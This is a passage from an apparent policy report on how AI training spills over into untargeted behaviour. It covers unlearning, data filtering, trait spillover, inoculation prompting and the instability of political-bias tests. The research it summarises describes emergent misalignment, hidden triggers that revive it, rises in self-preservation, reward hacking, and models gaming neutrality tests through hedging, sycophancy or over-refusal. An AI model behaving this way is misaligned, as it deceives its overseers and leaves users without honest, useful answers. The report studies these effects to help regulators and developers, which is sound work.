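Critics of unlearning object that it often hides knowledge without removing it. Rinberg and colleagues' results support this objection. The models did much worse on the exact WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics, which suggests that the methods had suppressed particular phrasings. In the Enron experiments, a simple recovery test found less than 1% of the personal data after unlearning, but a more demanding test recovered far more. *K-Bench* adds that standard benchmarks test only one channel, usually direct answers to questions, and count unlearning as successful once that channel stops leaking.

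The law may not require developers to remove every trace of the data from a model's weights. The EDPB's test for personal data depends on how likely the data is to be extracted, and Lemley and Cooper expect US copyright law to work in much the same way. Under either approach, a model might comply if ordinary users cannot get it to reproduce the data.

The Munich ruling is a problem for this reply because the judges objected to storage as well as output. They based the storage finding on the models' ability to reproduce the lyrics, so OpenAI could argue that a model no longer stores lyrics that nobody can elicit, but no court has tested that argument. The reply is also weaker for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, and the developer cannot repair copies it has already released.

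Collateral damage depends partly on how legislators and judges define what it means for a model to contain something. An output filter causes none, but it can satisfy only a rule about what the model outputs.

### Removing data before training

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by leaving material out of its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this on a large scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, though its aim was to limit misuse rather than to satisfy an erasure or copyright claim. Moonshot planned to publish the weights and did not want an open model to extend the frontier of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

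Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced a rise in its model's hacking ability during training to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with one trained with both included, using a test that requires a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel.

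The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing data therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

One likely reason is that the removal came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pretraining. Another likely reason is that finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing programs, and Moonshot deliberately kept the coding data. Rinberg and colleagues cite an argument from earlier research that models can rebuild a missing capability from harmless pieces of knowledge.

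Leaving out a song should work much better. If the developer finds every copy, the model has little to rebuild the lyric from, because general German text won't supply its particular words. Kimi's results also don't show whether the removal harmed other abilities. Moonshot advertised coding scores for the released model, such as 65.7% on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 test of coding agents, but measuring the removal's effect on ordinary programming would require a comparison with the unfiltered version.

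## How far spillover can be predicted and contained

In the experiments on misalignment, politics, refusals and unlearning, researchers found side effects by training a model and then testing it. Lawmakers write a rule before any developer has trained a model to follow it, so they need to know how much of the spillover anyone can predict and how much developers can prevent.

### The broadest measurement so far

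Hunter and colleagues' October 2026 study of 24 traits is the broadest measurement of spillover to date. They pushed models toward each trait by fine-tuning on examples, by reinforcement learning, with an instruction in the system prompt, or with eight example answers in the prompt. They used the nine-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, its base version and the much larger Nemotron.

Written out in full, their measure of spillover from trait A to trait B is

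S(A → B) = (L after − L before) / σ.

L is the average, over the test questions for trait B, of

log(q / (1 − q)), with q = (s + 0.5) / 101,

where s is the judge's score from 0 to 100. The 0.5 and the 101 stop scores of 0 and 100 from producing infinite values. σ is the spread of these values for trait B across the questions, in the original model and every version changed by the same method.

Suppose training a model to be cooperative moved the judge's score for power-seeking from 10 to 20 on every question. L would rise by 0.79, from −2.154 to −1.368. If σ were 1.5, the spillover would be 0.52. A move from 50 to 60 would raise L by only 0.40.

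In the 237 runs that succeeded in changing their target trait, the other traits changed by about a quarter as much on average. They also changed more when the target trait changed more, so a mandate that requires a large change in behavior should cause more side effects than one that requires a small change.

Some fine-tuning targets that sound harmless had worrying effects in all three models. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with requests to harm a particular person or group by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Fine-tuning a model to claim to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10. The cooperative models may have learned to go along with anyone who asks, but that wouldn't explain why they also became more punitive.

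Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. One model judged every answer, although a second judge scored a sample of 1,200 very similarly. Most of the traits concern personality, ethics or reasoning style, and none covers coding or factual knowledge. No example answer displays only one trait, so some of the measured spillover may come from the wording of the examples.

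### Which forecasts worked

The researchers then tried to forecast the spillover from fine-tuning on examples. They judged each forecast by its rank correlation with the results, which is 1 if the forecast puts all the effects in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the actual one.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
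| A system prompt asking for the target trait | 0.58 |
| Drift: the average effect of fine-tuning the same model toward other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning toward the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples with no particular target | 0.34 |
| Known correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The trained model's own forecasts | 0.24 |

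Much like an expert adviser to a legislature, Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions, test questions and scoring guides but not the results. It correctly predicted the direction of a change at most 64% of the time. Predictions based on human psychology were about as accurate overall but failed on cooperation, where they had models becoming kinder.

A second large study suggests that the wording of a requirement is a poor predictor of its side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The researchers trained four open models toward 49 of these values, one at a time, and tested the trained models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. A program that compared the written descriptions of two values could barely predict whether training for one would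 affect the other, scoring 0.05. The best methods compared the model's activations on answers for and against each value, and scored 0.45.

The 0.05 figure is for a simple measure of textual similarity, and a thoughtful reader would probably do better, as Claude did in the other study. But the better methods in both studies need access to a model, so they can't be applied to the text of a draft law alone.

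The same problem affects laws that impose several values at once, as Article 4 of the Chinese measures does. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 64 sets of six values, then tried to make it depart from its training by inserting an answer that contradicted it. Models were more resistant when the values in their set had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not significantly predict resistance.

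### Drift

Drift, the change that fine-tuning tends to cause whatever the target trait, predicted spillover as well as a system prompt did. In the Qwen chat model, fine-tuning on average raised claims of sentience by 0.72, lowered refusals of harmful requests by 0.56 and reduced care for the user by 0.99. Three fine-tuning runs on neutral examples moved the model in the same directions on average, but by less.

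These changes made the chat model more like its base version. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the chat and base models. Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning undoes some of the character that the developer's earlier training gave the model. If so, a developer that retrains a model to satisfy a new law may weaken the effects of earlier training meant to satisfy an older one.

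Some apparent drift may come from the model that wrote the training examples. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers that other models had written with no particular target. Llama's traits moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers when it was Qwen (a correlation of 0.90) or GPT-4.1-mini (0.71), but not detectably when it was Nemotron.

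Some side effects also seem to recur across very different training targets. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models toward 15 values, including some that a law might plausibly demand, such as legality, privacy and fairness. Positive values made the models safer, but all 15 values made them more sycophantic, more validating of users and more humanlike in their language. Developers could test for such consistent effects without knowing what the next mandate will require.

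### How untargeted traits spread in reinforcement learning

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how a trait that nobody rewards can grow during reinforcement learning. Biologists know it as the Price equation. For a trait that a judge can read off the answers,

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s,

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user (s = 1) and half don't (s = 0). If a training step makes each flattering answer 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05, and flattery rises from 50% to 55%. It doesn't matter why the flattering answers scored well.

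To test this, they trained a very small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from a user. The share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The formula tracked this change closely.

The formula can't make forecasts before training, because ω depends on the model that each step produces, but it is useful for monitoring during training. For example, a developer rewarding neutral answers could measure at every step whether vagueness was rising along with neutrality, and stop early if it was.

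### A penalty for changing anything else

Researchers have tested several ways to keep a trained behavior from spreading. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared some of them on a Qwen model with seven billion weights, which they fine-tuned separately on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defense lets the model learn the flaw on the trained subject, which stands in for the target behavior, but keeps it out of answers to general questions. These are averages over the four subjects, with one run each:

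| Defense | Misaligned answers to general questions | Flawed answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% ordinary data, picked at random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% ordinary data, picked by a selection method | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The penalty is the KL divergence that Soligo and colleagues used to obtain a narrow flaw. It cut spillover by more than 90%, but it also nearly halved how much the model learned of the target behavior, because here it applied to the training examples. In another test, the researchers taught the model arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model got 30% to 38% of the harder problems right without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The penalty did no harm on a reading test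 in Faroese. It seems to hinder learning most when the new behavior is furthest from the old, which is also when a mandate requires the most change.

Applying the penalty only to neutral text should interfere less with the target behavior. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tried this in nine experiments and still found it the weakest of the established methods they compared. They also argue that tests like Kaczér and colleagues' overrate any technique that stops a model from generalizing. Their own training data paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French while giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. A good method had to let the French spread to other subjects but not the dangerous advice. Behavior mandates usually also need the wanted trait to spread. A neutrality rule, for example, is meant to produce neutral answers on every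 contested subject, including those absent from the training examples.

The protection may not last, either. Kaczér and colleagues note that misalignment spread again in Soligo and colleagues' work after a little further training without the penalty.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means requesting an unwanted behavior in the training prompts but not afterward. In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. They think the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model less in that respect.

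The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" likewise reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned their narrow tasks. With the insecure code, a longer instruction saying that the model's code often had a subtle error also worked, but a similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not. Anthropic has used the technique to train its commercial models, and Riché and colleagues report that it cut misalignment from reward hacking in that training by 75% to 90%.

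A developer can only inoculate against a side effect it has thought of. Someone training for cooperation would have had to guess that the model might become more punitive, and then ask for punitiveness in the training prompts. The model must also produce the unwanted behavior when asked, so the method doesn't work for abilities the model doesn't yet have or behavior it has learned to refuse.

More seriously, the behavior may only be hidden. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model then gave misaligned answers under several innocent system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so under the truth-seeking prompt. Truth-seeking is one of the two principles in the US procurement order, so a federal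 agency could easily write a prompt like that.

The same study qualifies the result of Betley and colleagues' security-class experiment, in which asking for insecure code for teaching purposes seemed to prevent misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on those data behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

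Training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, stopped harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt from triggering misalignment. The inoculation prompt itself still triggered it in 11.6% of answers.

Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, caution that part of inoculation prompting's measured success may come from using different prompts in training and testing. The technique may also work poorly for some behaviors. To overcome sycophancy, a model has to stop agreeing with a false claim and also supply the correct answer, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculation rarely achieved the latter.

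Riché and colleagues propose replacing the instruction with a small, removable set of weights. They train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach them while the model learns the task, and then discard them. The simplest version left far fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting and worked on traits that a prompt can't bring out, but it weakened the trait the researchers wanted to keep.

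### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on the model's activations. Researchers find the directions that represent an unwanted concept and remove them while the model trains. For a single direction v of length 1, an activation h becomes

h − (h · v)v,

which has no component along v. Training then can't reduce its error by using the concept, so it has to find some other way to fit the examples.

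In the nine experiments by Riché and colleagues, concept ablation did worse on average than their adapters at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting on traits that a prompt can't bring out. These comparisons have wide uncertainty, and the ranking of methods varied a lot between experiments. Like inoculation, ablation requires someone to name the concept beforehand. A developer worried about political spillover could look for a partisan direction, as Tam did with congressional tweets, but would have no reason to look for a direction connected with insecure code.

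### Mixing in ordinary data

Developers can add ordinary examples to the training data without predicting the side effect. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, adding 5% ordinary data reduced spillover by about as much as the KL penalty, and the model still learned its target fully. Answers became less coherent as the share of randomly chosen examples grew. Choosing examples that a misaligned model predicts much less well than a normal one, and leaving out refusals, avoids this problem. This method needs misaligned models for comparison, so it protects best against a known kind of failure. The harmless twins that reduced over-refusal for López-Ávila and colleagues worked similarly.

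Mixing ordinary data into training can also leave misaligned behavior that standard questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on blends of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings. Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better. A model given 10,000 of them gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, which is low but about ten times its rate without the prompt.

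Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a hidden effect, so inspecting a dataset on its own can mislead.

### Previewing the effect before training

A developer can also estimate what a dataset will do before training on it, and then rewrite the data or choose another method. Graham and colleagues got mixed results from the simplest preview, which is to put a few training examples in the prompt. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, eight examples in the prompt predicted the spillover from fine-tuning well in the base version of Qwen (0.67) but poorly in the chat version (0.16), the kind of model an agency would buy. A plain instruction to show the trait was a better predictor in the chat version.

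Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to preview the effects of training on a dataset. They ran a model on every training example, averaged its activations at the last token, and added a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The training data contained hidden signals that shift a model's preferences, but neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything wrong with it.

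For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the preview was close in some cases and badly off in others. The share of answers naming the panda as its favorite animal rose from 13.4% to 30.0% after training, and the preview had predicted 25.8%. The share naming Ronald Reagan as its favorite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, but the preview had predicted only 22.0%. For New York, the preview predicted a rise, but the share fell sharply. A developer could use such a preview as a quick warning, but a preview that shows no problems wouldn't justify skipping the tests after training.

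### What lawmakers could learn, and when

Before a rule takes effect, a regulator could learn more from a trial than from asking experts to read the draft. The regulator would turn the draft into example answers and fine-tune several open models on them. Before and after the fine-tuning, it would run off-target tests, which measure behavior the training was not meant to change. This method of forecasting reached 0.71 in Hunter and colleagues' study. It also takes little compute. In *From Data to Behavior*, each timed fine-tuning run on a model with 12 to 14 billion weights took between half an hour and two hours on a single graphics processor.

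Such a trial would show which behaviors tend to shift, and in which direction, more reliably than how much they shift. It should include several models, because similar ones can react differently. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some snapshots from a model's pretraining more misaligned and others slightly safer.

The results would also depend on the training method, which most mandates leave to the developer. In Hunter and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples produced noticeably different side effects, even with the same target and model. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that a habit such as mentioning goblins spread to other contexts to widely varying degrees, depending on the fixed text placed in front of every training example. A regulator's trial would therefore better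 predict side effects for developers who train the way the regulator did, and two vendors could obey the same sentence of a law but end up with models that have different side effects.

Some effects will show up only in the finished model. Drift depends on the developer's earlier training of its model, which trials on open models can't reproduce. Hidden triggers depend on the format and wording of the training data, so off-target tests of a retrained model are likely to miss them unless the developer discloses what its training prompts looked like.

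## Tests of political bias and how stable their scores are

Comparing political bias scores from before and after training can reveal a side effect only if the scores would have stayed the same without the training. These scores often change for other reasons, such as the wording of a prompt. The tests also use different definitions of neutrality, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

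### Questionnaires

The oldest approach is to give a model a political quiz meant for people. The best known, the Political Compass, dates from 2001 and has 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Answers are scored from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). A score near zero on both axes counts as neutral, but most large models score on the libertarian left. Researchers still use the quiz, for instance in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which examines whether chatbots have changed with the politics of Washington.

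By 2024, several studies had found that a model's position on political bias tests could change when researchers reworded the prompt or let the model answer freely instead of picking an option, as *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

In a newer replication, *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass test to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 300 set-ups each, varying the language, the instructions, the order of the options and other factors. Changing the language often moved the score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Letting Qwen models reason before answering moved their scores 0.33 points left on the economic axis. The largest shifts came from telling a model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", which moved the social score 0.59 to 3.12 points toward the authoritarian end.

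Debevc and colleagues also worked out the quiz's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 random answer sheets to its website. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian range. Random answers average zero, which is a bigger problem for a neutrality test because a model that can't follow the questions scores as centrist. The smallest Gemma model, with one billion weights, scored near the center, and its individual answers leaned left no more often than chance.

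Questionnaires give fairly repeatable scores when their wording is fixed. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three quizzes ten times each, and differences between models accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in scores. It is less clear what the scores mean. The Political Compass's social axis had almost no correlation (0.05) with the authority axis of another quiz, SapplyValues, but a fairly strong negative correlation (−0.64) with that quiz's axis for cultural progressivism, so a model that looks authoritarian on the Compass may only be culturally conservative.

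### Public opinion as the yardstick

Another approach compares a model's answers with public opinion. Graham and colleagues used Pew survey questions, on which a neutral model would answer as much like Republicans as like Democrats.

Switzerland allows a stricter comparison because its citizens vote on specific laws several times a year. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that members of the Swiss parliament had also answered, and all of them came out left of the parliamentary average. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendum proposals and asked them to vote yes or no. Most of these models' votes were closest to the positions of center and center-right parties. Among the eight models that took both tests, a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. The format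 may explain part of the change, since the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two.

GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual results 97.9% of the time, and Grok 4.20's matched 60.4% of the time. The prompts included each vote's title and date, so some models may have memorized the result. Grok's low score had little to do with a left or right leaning, since it voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. Consistency across the four national languages ranged from 50% for Mistral's model to 98% for GPT-5.4.

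People can also judge the answers. For *Measuring perceived slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. An answer counts as neutral if people don't perceive it as slanted. Respondents from both parties saw nearly all the models as leaning toward the Democrats, Google's least and OpenAI's most, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The researchers caution that people may perceive accurate information as slanted, so a model could improve its score by leaving out facts that one side dislikes.

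### Matched requests

A paired-prompt test counts a model as neutral if it helps both political sides equally well, whatever its own leanings. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one with 1,350 pairs of requests, ranging from persuasive essays to jokes, on 150 topics. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers in each pair are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges the other side.

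In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt from its consumer service, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. The company acknowledges that such differences can affect the results.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

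OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores one answer at a time. The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A neutral answer avoids five faults, and GPT-5 grades each answer for them: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

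Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so a law requiring no detectable bias would be impossible to satisfy on this test.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including recipes and code, show any sign of political bias. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, that estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of the political answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, in a test by the company Forum AI, four major chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. The two figures don't contradict each other,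 because Forum AI asked only about the news and also failed answers for inaccuracy or poor sourcing.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, the newspaper asked six models questions from the study by Westwood and his coauthors, with a limit of 30 words per answer. As Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains, a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one, or both. A neutral model would give both. These are the shares of answers, with most of the figures from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*:

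| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI's Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite called Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, which is true if balance is measured by the gap between left-only and right-only answers, seven points for each. But Grok comes fourth out of six in the share of answers that present both sides, because it often took one side, sometimes the left and sometimes the right.

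The Post asked every question five times and found that the shares stayed about the same. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did replicate them, and then changed the set-up one step at a time. Here are the shares of left-only answers, starting with the newspaper's own figures:

| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
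|---|---|---|
| As published | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Questions counted as "fringe" if fewer than 30% of Democrats favored the left-coded answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favored the right-coded one. One was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Gemini argued both sides, which counted as balance in the newspaper's test. The system prompt contained no political instructions, but it told models not to give "the essay" a title. The LessWrong writer suspects that the word "essay" encouraged one-sided arguments.

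The LessWrong post criticizes the newspaper and President Trump's claims about AI bias, but its own stricter scoring still found a left-leaning preference in GPT-5.5. Two other models rescored the answers in the last row of the table and rated 72.6% of them as showing at least some preference for the left. The figure for the same answers is 15.8% or 72.6%, depending on whether a brief mention of the other side is enough for an answer to count as balanced.

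### How rankings change between tests

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's even-handedness test alongside their own two measures, one of rhetoric and one of helpfulness:

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness | Consistent rhetoric | Consistent helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

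If the pass mark were 80%, GPT-5.5 would pass the first test and fail the other two. It scores almost the same as Gemini on even-handedness, though the Post found that 93% of Gemini's answers gave both sides, compared with 17% of GPT-5.5's. The models rank in the same order in the first two columns. But DeepSeek ranks first on helpfulness and third on even-handedness, although Phan and colleagues designed their helpfulness measure along similar lines to Anthropic's test.

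Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average of any commercial model on Phan and colleagues' two measures, at 67.5%, and Grok 4.3 had the worst, at 48.4%. Grok 4, an earlier version, had scored 96% on Anthropic's test, which Anthropic ran with xAI's system prompt.

Audits for other kinds of bias have the same problem. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of gender bias on ten leading models. Eight detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Tests that forced a choice mostly found a preference for women, while models writing freely tended to follow male stereotypes. With so few models, the study could have missed weak agreement, but probably not strong agreement.

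### Changing the judge

Most newer tests use a language model as the judge, and its individual verdicts can be inconsistent. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test about international conflicts, Claude read each pair of answers in both orders and gave the pair the same total score only 44% of the time. Averages over many pairs were much more consistent. Claude's overall scores for the tested models correlated at 0.97 with those of a second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, but GLM-4.7 gave every model a higher bias score. Changing the judge would therefore hardly affect how models rank, but could change which ones pass a fixed threshold.

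Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs of answers when judging even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two AI graders' overall scores for the models correlated at 0.86. The graders differed most on Llama 4, which Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes to a difference in standards. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude did not pass such pairs.

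A judge that does well on one benchmark may also be unreliable on others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a general study of AI judges, found that ten of the 21 moved at least four places in the rankings between benchmarks.

### What happens when the score becomes the target

A developer under a neutrality mandate has a reason to train its model to do well on whatever test the buyer uses, and a model can raise its score by hedging, refusing or echoing the user.

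People and AI judges both tend to reward hedging. When Westwood and his coauthors told models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people rated them as more neutral, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Debevc and colleagues may have seen the same effect on the Compass. When told to be a centrist, the largest Gemma model kept most of its lean but expressed it more mildly. Its share of "strongly" answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, while the share that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%.

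Prompts caused those effects, but training could spread the vagueness to work unrelated to partisan politics, such as summarizing a contract dispute for an agency. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained to maximize an imperfect score for legal reasoning became "perpetually non-committal" and used more jargon and citations. One metric meant to monitor its training rose to about 0.99 while almost all of its answers were wrong.

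A model can score well on any test that measures only whether the two sides got the same treatment by refusing to answer both. Barmettler had to leave Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the referendum results because it declined to vote on 98% of the proposals in the main condition. The experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues suggests that training a model to pass such tests would likely make it refuse too much, including harmless questions outside politics. A vendor would gain less from refusals on Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, because Anthropic reports refusals separately and OpenAI counts unjustified ones as bias.

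A model can also pass a test of equal help by echoing the user, so training to pass one would probably make the model more sycophantic and more willing to agree with false or ugly claims. Experiments by Debevc and colleagues suggest how bad this could get. An instruction to accept each statement's premise raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. OpenAI's test penalizes amplifying the user's politics, but a paired test needs a separate measure to detect it.

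Phan and colleagues trained a model with paired rewards that fail in opposite ways. Its score also rose on a test from outside its training, from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's pairs. Using a test that was not the training target is a simple way to check whether a model has learned more than how to score well with one grader.

### The case for an imperfect test

Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, but argues that a shared standard would benefit the industry and its customers. Without a published test, officials would have to judge models by anecdotes, and each vendor could choose its own definition. Publishing a test also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. The LessWrong writer was able to show how much a 30-word limit mattered because The Washington Post had printed its prompt, and Phan and colleagues were able to compare Anthropic's test with their own because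 Anthropic had released its prompts.

This is a good reason to publish tests but a weaker reason to write a pass mark into a contract. A vendor can train on published prompts, so a buyer would need to write new ones by the same method. A pass mark would also depend on the judge, and possibly on the prompt.

Scores were steadiest when averaged over many prompts and used to judge whole models instead of single answers. For a quiz, that means varying the language, the wording and the order of the options, as Debevc and colleagues did. Free-form answers to matched requests, graded by more than one judge, are closer to how people use the models. Short forced answers gave the least steady scores, since the word limit alone accounted for 18 points of GPT-5.5's score in the LessWrong replication.

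Regulators checking for spillover can run the same test on a model before and after training, which makes their job easier than that of buyers comparing vendors. The test's constant errors then largely cancel out, but errors that depend on the model's style do not. For example, if training for an unrelated mandate made a model's answers shorter, the model could appear to have moved left simply because it had less room to mention the other side.

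## Evidence on whether political neutrality costs factual accuracy

An answer can pass a bias test and still be false. US procurement rules call for both truth and balance, under the names "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A model can easily satisfy both on most questions, but this becomes harder when the political sides disagree about a fact.

Climate change is the standard example. Scientists agree that human activity has driven most of the warming since 1950, and denial is more common on the far right. Compare a question about values, such as what share of a budget should go to schools, which no amount of evidence can settle. "Neutral" has at least three meanings, and they produce different answers to the two questions:

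| Meaning of neutral | Did humans cause most of the warming since 1950? | What share of the budget should go to schools? |
|---|---|---|
| Take no side | Decline to say | Explain what the choice depends on, without naming a share |
| Give both sides equal space | Present scientists and skeptics as equally credible | Argue for more spending, then for less |
| Follow the evidence | Yes | Report what studies say about the effects of spending |

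Any of these answers on schools would satisfy both US principles, but on climate only "yes" is truthful. Whether "yes" also counts as neutral depends on whether the official reading it considers the scientific consensus a partisan judgment. The OMB memorandum doesn't specify which principle takes priority when they conflict. However, a footnote says truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, so agencies can weigh the two differently depending on the use.

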